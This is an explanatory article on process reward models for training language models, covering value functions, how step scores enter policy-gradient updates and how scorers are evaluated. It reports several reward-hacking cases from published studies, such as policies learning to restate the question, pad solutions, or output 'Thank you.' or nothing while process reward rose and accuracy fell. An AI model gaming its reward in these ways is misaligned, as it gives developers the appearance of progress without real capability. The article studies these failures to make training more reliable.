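# How to decide whether a process reward model is reliable enough to train on

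## What a process reward model is and what a value function must estimate

A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that scores the intermediate steps of a piece of work, most often the reasoning a language model writes on its way to an answer. Researchers developed the idea in 2022 and 2023 on school and competition mathematics, where one early mistake can make everything after it wrong. They have since built PRMs for reasoning about images and for AI agents that act over many turns. A PRM can help choose among several answers, or it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The scores need to be more reliable for training than for choosing answers, because a bad score in training changes the model that writes all later answers instead of affecting only one.

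Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper that much of the later work builds on, illustrate their labelling tool with a small algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A solution runs like this:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
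4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 14.

Each line of the solution is a step, and the problem together with the lines written so far is a prefix. The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prefix, it assigns a probability to each possible next step. A rollout is one complete continuation that the policy writes from a prefix. An outcome reward depends only on the last line, and is 1 if the answer is 14 and 0 otherwise. Process rewards assign a number to every line.

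### Value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning used value functions to score partial attempts long before anyone trained a PRM. The value of a prefix s, V(s), is the probability that the attempt succeeds if a specified policy continues from s. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same probability after adding step a to s. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better step a is than the policy's average step from s.

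Suppose a small model continues the prefix ending at line 3 in one of three ways. The figures are invented but consistent with each other.

| Next step | Probability | Correct? | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So 5x = 2(3x − 7)." | 0.6 | yes | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| "We are looking for the numerator, x." | 0.2 | yes | 0.7 | 0 |
| "So 5x = 6x − 7." | 0.2 | no | 0.1 | −0.6 |

The value of the prefix is the average of the Q column, weighted by the probabilities: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.7. Writing a step only appends text, so Q(s, a) is also the value of the longer prefix. The advantage of a step is therefore the value after it minus the value before it, as Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress*. If a model gets V right at every prefix, every advantage can be computed from its estimates.

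These numbers are meaningful only for a specified policy. Suppose a stronger solver writes K rollouts from a prefix and succeeds if any of them is correct. Its success probability is 1 − (1 − Q)^K, a formula that Setlur and colleagues use for this comparison. With K = 32, the botched expansion in the bottom row rises from 0.1 to about 0.97, and the correct step in the top row rises from 0.9 to almost 1. The gap between the two steps is 0.8 for the small model but about 0.03 for the strong one, even though the algebra in the steps is the same. A value function for training therefore has to estimate the success probability of the policy being trained, at the prefixes that policy actually reaches.

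Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, learns such a function by training a value model alongside the policy, typically one of comparable size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to avoid training this second model. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same problem, scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If three out of four attempts at the fraction problem reach 14, each success gets +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. Because GRPO compares each attempt only with others in its group, it often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With an outcome reward, every line of the failed attempt gets −1.73, including lines 1 to 3, which are correct. A PRM is attractive for training because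 its scores could penalise the line that contains the error.

Best-of-N, the other common use, does not update the policy. It samples N attempts at a problem, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. Their PRM selected correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so this result shows how well the PRM chooses answers but is not direct evidence about training with it.

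### A correct step and a promising step

The literature uses the name "PRM" for models that estimate either of two quantities. One is whether a step is correct, which doesn't depend on later steps, and the other is the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, says a PRM estimates whether a step is "useful or correct", which could cover both. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) separates the two most sharply, using "PRM" only for models that judge correctness and "value model" for those that predict later success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also defines PRMs by step correctness, but notes that other researchers define them as something like value functions. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model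 Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for both kinds, which is the more practical usage because people train policies on both.

In the middle row of the table, the step "We are looking for the numerator, x" is true, so a perfect judge of correctness scores it near 1. A perfect value function gives 0.7, the same as before the step, and the advantage is zero because the policy is no closer to the answer. If a policy were rewarded with the correctness score for each line, it could get high reward by restating the problem.

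Human annotators encountered such steps early on. Lightman and colleagues gave them three labels: "positive" for a step that is correct and makes progress, "neutral" for one that is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and "negative" for the rest. In the first phase, when annotators could steer the solutions, many solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps. The scoring rule that worked best for selecting solutions still counted neutral steps as good. This does little harm when the solutions are finished and have already reached an answer. Rewarding neutral steps in training looks much riskier, and basing the reward on a high probability of success doesn't remove the risk by itself. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with the Q-values of a strong solver, which can succeed from almost any step, the resulting policies only rephrased the question, a clear case of reward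 hacking.

In the bottom row, the policy concludes from 5x = 6x − 7 that x = 7. Suppose it then checks the result, finds that 7/14 is 1/2 and not 2/5, returns to line 3 and arrives at 14. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, and it treats any prefix that contains an error as erroneous. The correctness label therefore turns to "wrong" at the slip and stays "wrong" even after the policy reaches the right answer. The value falls from 0.7 to 0.1 at the slip, rises to perhaps 0.9 when the check exposes the error, and ends at 1. The slip thus has an advantage of −0.6 and the check an advantage of +0.8. For training, the value seems a better description than the correctness label, because catching a mistake is a habit worth reinforcing and the permanent "wrong" gives it no credit.

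Many correctness datasets avoid the problem by labelling steps only up to the first error. Lightman and colleagues did so partly to keep their comparison with outcome labels simple, and Gadetsky and colleagues do so because the meaning of correctness becomes ambiguous after an error. Both reasons are sensible, but they leave the PRM with no labelled examples of recovery, while a value function must still assign values to the steps after an error. Solutions that reach the right answer despite faulty steps are not rare. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand a sample of right-answer solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found faulty steps in a substantial share, which grew with the difficulty of the problems.

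Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, prove that under an ideal policy the success probability rises with each further correct step and falls with each further wrong one, and that after any wrong step it is well below its starting value. Their proof assumes that the policy, given a correct prefix, is far more likely to continue correctly than to err, and that it is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. A policy that still needs training may be far from meeting these assumptions. On a problem well beyond its ability, it fails from almost every prefix, so correct and incorrect steps both have a value close to zero.

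### Where the step labels come from

A PRM's labels mostly determine which of the two quantities it learns. The oldest source of labels is human annotation. Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To join the main phase of the work, annotators had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM had rated highly but that had a wrong final answer, reasoning that each must contain a step the PRM had misjudged. These labels record correctness, though the split between positive and neutral also partly reflects progress. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human annotation as high-fidelity but expensive and limited in scale.

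Monte Carlo rollouts can label steps without human annotators. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They had a separate language model, the "completer", write eight continuations from each step and counted how many reached the correct answer. The soft label is the share that do, and the hard label is "good" if at least one does. If one rollout in eight recovers from the step 5x = 6x − 7, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is "good". A soft label estimates Q, but Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that the estimate is noisy with so few rollouts.

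The process reward model (PRM) in Math-Shepherd estimates the Q-function of the completer, LLemma-7B, rather than those of the policies it was used to train, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. The training still worked. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model, which learns to score complete solutions, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. So a PRM can help without being an exact value function for the policy it trains, at least with the modest models of 2023 and over a short run.

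The remaining source of step labels is another language model, which judges each step. Like human annotations, its labels are meant to show whether a step is correct, but they include the judge's mistakes. Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without verdicts or answer keys. They take the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step, score a batch of solutions together, and train the PRM to find the most plausible position of the first error.

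Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on all three kinds of label and tested them in two ways. The first was best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks. The second was ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones.

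| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotation (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order of the three PRMs reverses from one test to the other. I would not put much weight on the best-of-8 column alone, since the spread is one point and plain majority voting, at 66.2, beat all three PRMs.

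The gaps on ProcessBench are far larger. The rollout and judge rows use the same problems and solutions, so the difference between them comes from the labels alone. PRM800K also has different solutions, which could contribute to its gap.

In the same paper, a model trained on PRM800K located the error in an average of 38.2% of ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. The same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels averaged 3.8%. That is very poor for a detector of mistakes but much less clearly a fault in a value function, because a policy that often recovers from a slip has a high chance of success after it. Zhang and colleagues want a detector, so they kept only the solutions on which rollouts and judge agreed about where the error lay, roughly 40% of the data. Training on this filtered data matched training on the judge's labels on ProcessBench with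 far fewer samples, but it also moves the PRM further from estimating value.

A PRM's scores may represent correctness, another solver's probability of success, or a mixture of the two. The source of the labels hints at which. Good results in choosing among answers don't establish that the scores will work in training. Liu and colleagues find that the advantage of PRMs over outcome rewards is less clear in reinforcement learning than in answer selection. Training runs are expensive, and a policy can learn a lot from bad scores before anyone notices, so developers need to know which measurements can show, before training, that the scores are safe to use.

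## How the score enters the policy update

A PRM error that wrecks one training run can be harmless in another, depending on where the algorithm puts the score. PPO, GRPO and their relatives are all policy-gradient methods. They adjust the policy's parameters along an estimate of the following gradient, in the form that Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) use in *VinePPO*:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

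Here J is the expected outcome reward, and E is an average over attempts sampled from the policy π. ∇log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make step a more likely after prefix s. The advantage A sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. Nobody knows the true advantages, so every method estimates them, and a PRM's score can enter that estimate in four ways. The score is V(s) + e(s), where V is the true value under the current policy and e is the error.

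The three continuations of line 3 in the fraction problem can serve as a test case: the correct expansion (probability 0.6, advantage +0.2), the restatement (probability 0.2, advantage 0) and the botched expansion (probability 0.2, advantage −0.6). Suppose each step's only adjustable parameter is its logit, and a softmax converts the logits to probabilities. The expected update to a logit is the step's probability times the amount by which its estimated advantage exceeds the average. If the advantage estimates are exact, the three updates are +0.12, 0 and −0.12.

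### As a baseline

The safest use is to subtract the score of the prefix from the final outcome R, so that R − V(s) − e(s) stands in for the advantage. Any subtracted term b(s) that depends only on the prefix contributes nothing to the average update:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s)
= b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

An error in the prefix's score, however large, cancels out of the expected update because the probabilities of the next steps always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero. If the PRM scores the prefix at 0.9 instead of 0.7, the three estimated advantages each fall by 0.2, to 0, −0.2 and −0.8. Their probability-weighted average also falls by 0.2, to −0.2, so the expected updates are still +0.12, 0 and −0.12.

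The error in the baseline does add noise to the update. With a single sampled attempt, the variance of the update, summed over the three logits, is about 0.13 with the exact baseline, 0.19 with the wrong one and 0.27 with none. For the same precision, the wrong baseline needs about 50% more attempts than the exact one, but still fewer than no baseline. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that the value function is the baseline that minimises variance under suitable conditions. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) calls it near-optimal, which fits this example, where a baseline of 0.53 would give slightly lower variance than the exact baseline of 0.7.

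The proof requires the baseline to be independent, given the prefix, of the continuation it is used to judge. A score for the finished attempt would violate this condition. GRPO's group average also violates it slightly, because the average includes the attempt being judged. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this shrinks the average update by a quarter in a group of four, without changing its direction.

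A baseline, like a plain outcome reward, can't identify the step that contains the error. To do that, the algorithm also has to use the score after each step.

### As an advantage

Subtracting the score before a step from the score after it gives a one-step advantage with an error of e(s′) − e(s), where s is the prefix before the step and s′ is the prefix with the step added. The e(s) part cancels by the proof above, but e(s′) cancels only if it is equal for all the alternative next steps, because s′ contains the step whose probability the update changes. Errors that differ between these steps harm the update, so for this use an evaluator needs to measure how well the PRM orders them.

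If the PRM scores the restatement at 0.95 instead of 0.7 and gets everything else right, the estimated advantages become +0.2, +0.25 and −0.6, and the expected updates become +0.09, +0.04 and −0.13. The policy still moves away from the botched expansion, but it also starts to restate the question more often. If the PRM keeps overscoring the restatement, restating eventually becomes the most likely step, because its score of 0.95 is higher than the next best score, 0.9. Sampling more attempts reduces the noise in the update but doesn't correct this error.

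Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method in PPO, lets developers choose how much to trust the scores. It starts from the one-step error δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is any reward received at that step, and adds later errors with shrinking weights to get δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes the method as a balance between bias and variance. At λ = 0, the estimate is the one-step advantage. At λ = 1, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the outcome minus a baseline. For values in between, an error in the score k prefixes ahead enters the estimate with weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹.

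A high λ protects well against isolated PRM errors but much less against persistent ones. At λ = 0.95, the 0.25 error on the restatement adds only 0.0125 to its estimated advantage. But a PRM that overrates a restatement may well overrate the prefixes that follow it. If the same error persists over the next ten prefixes, the weights add up to 0.40 and the bias is 0.10.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how more accurate value estimates affect PPO training. They kept PPO's settings but replaced its learned value network with the average outcome of nine fresh rollouts from each prefix. This average is noisy but unbiased, whereas a learned scorer repeats its error every time it scores the same prefix. The value network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which is healthy by the usual measure, but its estimates were biased and it often rated hopeless prefixes as good. With rollouts,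 a 1.1-billion-parameter model matched PPO's peak accuracy in about a ninth of the updates and a third of the time. The speedup was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which needed 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time.

### As a shaping potential

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to help a learner whose real reward comes late, but these rewards can teach the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells a case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal collected its shaping rewards by riding in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state, called a potential, and γ is the discount on later rewards.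 They also proved that no other form of shaping reward guarantees this in every task.

This is because the terms cancel when they are summed over an attempt. Suppose γ = 1, as is common for language models, and the PRM's score is the potential. If the prefixes of an attempt score 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the potential is 0 when the attempt ends, the shaping rewards are +0.2, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.8. They sum to −0.7, the starting score with its sign reversed. If the PRM had wrongly scored the third prefix at 0.1, the middle rewards would be −0.8 and +0.7, but the sum would still be −0.7. An agent that rides in a circle now gets no net shaping reward, because it loses the reward for moving toward the goal when it moves away again.

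*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why the potential has to be zero at the end. For an attempt of N steps, the shaped return is the original return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the policy does, but the final potential Φ(s_N) depends on where the attempt ends. In the paper's counterexample, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the learner prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

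*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a potential that is zero at the question and equals the response's score at the end. When the shaping rewards are summed over an attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving a bonus equal to the final score. By Grześ's equation, such a bonus can change which policy is best, so the cancellation alone does not prove the paper's invariance theorem.

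If the end of the episode is handled properly, the scores don't have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds whether or not the potential is correct, and even if it changes during training. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on a learner as changing its initial estimates of the action values. A bad potential therefore slows learning as a bad initial estimate would, but enough experience can correct it.

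The guarantee has limited value for policy gradients. The shaping rewards from any prefix s to the end of the attempt sum to −Φ(s), so they act only as a baseline in a method that credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. GRPO in its usual form compares whole attempts at the same problem. The shaping rewards add the same total to every attempt, so subtracting the group average removes them and the score has no effect.

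Normalising the rewards step by step breaks the guarantee. The process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average step reward from every step before adding them up. Suppose two attempts start from a prefix with potential 0.7 and take 4 and 10 steps. Each attempt's shaping rewards sum to −0.7, so the average over the 14 steps is −0.1. After subtracting that average from every step, the totals are −0.3 for the short attempt and +0.3 for the long one. This rewards the policy for writing more steps, although both attempts had the same total before. Dividing by a common standard deviation changes the size of the gap but doesn't remove it.

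*TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, uses a difference of potentials as its process signal but then applies GRPO's normalisation. It therefore rightly calls the theorem a soundness argument and does not claim invariance for the whole method. If a judge whose answers vary scores the same prefix twice, the two scores may not cancel, so an implementation should score each prefix once and reuse the number.

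### As a reward in its own right

Many systems add the scores themselves to the reward instead of the differences. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) describes a similar reward for agents whose attempts can run to 192,000 tokens. The reward at each step is the performance reward plus weighted process and speed rewards. The process reward favours well-structured reasoning and penalises mixed languages and malformed tool calls.

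Adding scores in this way changes the objective from the expected outcome to the expected outcome plus a weighted total of the scores. Errors in the scores no longer average out or cancel, and better optimisation makes the policy exploit them more effectively. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that bad outputs from a language model used for scoring in this way can change which policy is optimal, and recommends the potential form unless developers can justify something more general.

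*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) used GRPO with a fixed-weight process reward to train a model to edit video with tools. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model continued to gather evidence, which the process reward encouraged, and often stopped before committing to a result. Phasing out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline, but the final score on the first three task types was 0.568, barely above the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone.

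The way the algorithm combines step scores matters as much as their accuracy. Summing them rewards length, so four steps scored 0.9 each earn 3.6, while a solution padded to ten such steps earns 9.0. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses in general can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending. Using the minimum step score instead gives both solutions 0.9, so padding doesn't increase the reward.

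The mean is also 0.9 for both, but a policy can offset a mistake in the mean by padding the solution with high-scoring steps. Three steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have a mean of 0.7. Six more steps at 0.9 raise the mean to 0.82 and leave the minimum at 0.1. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean and the minimum on medical multiple-choice questions, using a medical PRM for the reward and no answer key. With the mean, the reward climbed to nearly 1.0 while accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model. With the minimum, the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

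With the minimum, one false alarm decides the reward for the whole attempt, and longer attempts have more chances of a false alarm. If the PRM wrongly gives 5% of good steps a low score, independently of one another, a flawless four-step solution has a 19% chance of a low reward and a ten-step one a 40% chance. The minimum also gives no credit for recovery. If the policy gets the expansion wrong but corrects the error and reaches 14, its reward is still the 0.1 it got for that step. That makes some sense for scores that represent correctness, but it is a poor way to combine estimates of value.

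### PURE and the limits of the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, ran the most informative test of summing step scores against taking their minimum. Their method, PURE, is motivated by a mismatch between best-of-N selection, which often judges a solution by its worst step, and reinforcement learning, which adds up the step rewards. Summing also lets the range of values grow with the number of steps, which makes training less stable. In an accompanying blog post, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they didn't use the product, another common choice for selection, because it can't handle negative scores and shrinks towards zero in long solutions.

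PURE assigns the lowest step score to every step up to and including the one that received it, and zero to later steps. In practice it approximates this by weighting the step rewards so that the lowest one dominates. Its PRM, trained on the human labels of PRM800K, had an average F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench, where the previous best was 56.5.

The policies were trained on about 8,000 MATH problems with three kinds of reward: the PRM alone, verified answers alone, or the PRM on every problem plus verified answers on a random tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint of each run.

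| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Verified only | PRM + a tenth verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM alone, the paper prints an average of 49.3, but the five scores it lists average 48.3, the same as for verified answers. The mixed reward averages 53.3, but almost all of its lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it reached 82.5% and the other two rewards each reached 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the mixed reward averages 46.0 and the others 45.4 and 45.3. On the other two models, its lead depends less on AMC23 and is still roughly 2.5 points without it. The runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many updates as the run with verified answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

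Results from the best checkpoint don't show how the runs ended. When Cheng and colleagues summed the scores, training collapsed at step 25, with or without verified answers, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30%, below where it started. Summing had made the "thinking" steps at the start of a solution more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, so the policy learned to produce thinking steps without solving the problem. When they used the minimum score instead, the PRM-only run lasted until step 270, after which the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. All of their PRM-only runs eventually failed, even at half the learning rate of the other runs.

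Taking the minimum doesn't prevent the late failure, in which the policy learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more text follows, so it didn't penalise these responses for stopping there. An attempt with no reasoning also has no faulty step to lower the minimum. Fan and colleagues block the simplest version of this failure by giving zero reward to any attempt without a readable answer.

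A third failure came from the baseline. When Cheng and colleagues computed it per step, solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the policy learned to write each solution as one very long step. They fixed this by computing the baseline per token.

Verified answers on about 800 problems kept training stable for the full 500 steps. The balance between process rewards and rewards for verified answers still mattered. Doubling the process rewards on Qwen2.5-7B led training to collapse at step 365. Long, repetitive responses had begun to reach answers that the verifier marked correct, and the policy learned to produce such responses within five updates.

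Gadetsky and colleagues later reran the PURE set-up with two PRMs of their own, trained on the same solutions with and without human labels. The two were almost equally good at choosing answers, with best-of-8 averages of 60.0 and 60.1. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the human-labelled PRM collapsed in under 50 iterations, while training with the other finished with no sign of reward hacking. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, both PRMs were hacked. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems didn't reliably help the human-labelled PRM, since hacking cut short at least one run on each model with reported results for that combination. So neither the minimum nor a small share of verified answers guarantees that a PRM is safe to train on, and accuracy at choosing answers didn't predict which PRM would better resist hacking.

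### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024 to keep the outcome reward and add a bonus for progress. The bonus for a step is the change it makes in the success probability of a separate policy, the prover. Write π for the policy in training, μ for the prover and α for the weight of the bonus. The factor that multiplies ∇log π(a | s) is then

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

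The prover has to differ from the policy because otherwise the bonus adds nothing. With μ = π, the expression equals (1 + α) A^π(s, a) + V^π(s). The last term is a baseline and drops out, leaving the ordinary outcome update multiplied by 1 + α. Crediting each step with only its own change also matters, because changes summed to the end of the attempt would telescope into another copy of the outcome and a baseline.

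A prover is useful when its success rates differ clearly between good and bad steps, even where the policy's own rates barely differ. Suppose the policy succeeds 5% of the time after a good step and 1% after a bad one. A prover that gives the policy four attempts, and succeeds if any is correct, would succeed 19% and 4% of the time, widening the gap from 4 points to 15. With far more attempts the gap closes again, as it did with 32 attempts at the fraction problem, so a prover can be too strong as well as too weak. Setlur and colleagues prove, for an idealised learner with exact values, that the guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's advantages over the policy's steps and shrinks if the prover and the policy disagree too much about which steps are good.

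"Rewarding Progress" trained PRMs to predict the prover's advantages and used them to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Test accuracy on MATH was more than 7% higher than with a learned outcome reward alone, and training needed about a sixth of the samples. The weaker 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models. The policies surpassed their provers within a few updates, but the fixed PRMs kept helping. So a PRM may not need to estimate the current policy's value, at least when the outcome reward already supplies that part of the update. An error in the predicted progress still biases the update as it would in a one-step advantage, scaled by α.

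### What each use requires

| Use of the score | Effect of an error e(s) | What the PRM must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline subtracted from the outcome | More variance, no bias | A rough success rate for the prefix, independent of the continuation |
| One-step advantage | The error after the step biases the update | Differences between alternative next steps under the current policy |
| GAE | An error k prefixes ahead has weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹ | The same differences, less strictly as λ approaches 1; no persistent bias |
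| Shaping potential | Cancels over the attempt; can slow learning | One consistent score per prefix; the algorithm must set the final potential to zero and not centre rewards step by step |
| Added reward, summed | Changes the objective, more so in longer attempts | The total for every kind of attempt the policy might discover, including padded ones |
| Added reward, minimum | The lowest score decides the whole reward | A low score somewhere in every bad attempt, even an empty one, and few false alarms |
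| Progress under a prover, with the outcome reward | Biases the update in proportion to α | Changes in the success rate of a prover that separates the policy's steps and broadly agrees with it |

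## Telling successful from failing attempts: discrimination, calibration and spread

The easiest way to check a scorer is to sample attempts and see whether the successful ones score higher. With a PRM, an evaluator can use the score of a prefix or a single number for the whole attempt, such as its lowest step score. Evaluators usually summarise the comparison with the AUC, which measures ranking, and the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures whether the scores work as probabilities. Even when a scorer does very well on both, a policy trained on it can learn nothing.

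### Ranking and calibration

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose the policy makes five attempts at the fraction problem. The three that reach 14 score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two that don't score 0.6 and 0.2. The scorer correctly ranks five of the six pairs of a success and a failure, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

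AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, an evaluator accepts every attempt that scores above some threshold, lowers the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, and plots the share of successes accepted against the share of failures accepted. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on evaluation, warns that the AUC compresses this curve into one number. Two scorers with the same AUC can have very different curves.

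The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether 90% of the attempts that score 0.9 succeed. For that, an evaluator sorts the attempts into bins by score, often ten of them, and compares each bin's average score with its success rate:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |success rate in bin m − average score in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of attempts in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to 60 attempts, of which 42 succeed, and 0.2 to 40 attempts, of which 8 succeed. The success rate in the upper bin is 0.7, so the gap between score and success rate is 0.2. In the lower bin the success rate is 0.2, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, and the AUC is 0.74. Changing every 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the ECE to 0 but leaves the AUC at 0.74.

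A scorer can have a low ECE without being able to tell successful attempts from failing ones. Half of these 100 attempts succeed, so a scorer that gives 0.5 to every one of them has an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5.

How much calibration matters depends on how the algorithm uses the score. A score used as a baseline, or as a value in GAE, enters the calculation without rescaling, so one that is 0.2 too high adds noise or bias. GRPO normalises scores within each group, which removes any constant error and any change of scale. Suppose two successes and two failures score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 under one scorer, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 under another. The ECE is 0.10 for the first scorer and 0.45 for the second, but both give each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1.

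### Why pooled figures mislead

Evaluators often compute one AUC over all the attempts at all the problems in a benchmark. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. Suppose also that a scorer uses only the difficulty, giving 0.9 to every attempt at an easy problem and 0.1 to every attempt at a hard one. Then 90% of successes come from easy problems and 90% of failures come from hard ones, so random pairs of a success and a failure divide up as follows.

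| Success comes from | Failure comes from | Share of pairs | Ranking | Contribution to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 0.81 | Correct | 0.81 |
| Either kind | The same kind | 0.18 | Tied | 0.09 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 0.01 | Wrong | 0 |

The scorer's pooled AUC is 0.90, but it gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so every pair within a problem is tied and the AUC there is 0.50. GRPO compares only attempts at the same problem, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. The ECE is exactly zero, so it doesn't reveal the fault either. The scorer can't serve as the reward, but it can serve as a baseline, because it outputs the problem's success rate, which is what a baseline should estimate.

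In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) use the same example with the same numbers, then show that real data behave much like it. They tested programs that read the first part of an attempt and predict whether it will fail, using attempts by seven models at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. These programs had a pooled AUC of 0.62 to 0.63, while a score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the issue reached 0.92. In 99.66% of the success–failure pairs, the two attempts were at different issues.

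A simple formula explains why the pooled figure is so insensitive. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits it into two parts:

pooled AUC = w × AUC within problems + (1 − w) × AUC between problems

The weight w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. If a benchmark has n problems and equally many attempts at each, w can't exceed 1/n. With 500 problems, w is at most 0.2%, so if the within-problem AUC falls from 1 to 0.5, its contribution to the pooled AUC falls by at most 0.001. With one attempt per problem, w is zero and the within-problem AUC can't be computed. A scorer can get a high pooled AUC by tracking only problem difficulty or by recognising flawed attempts, which also helps it rank pairs from different problems.

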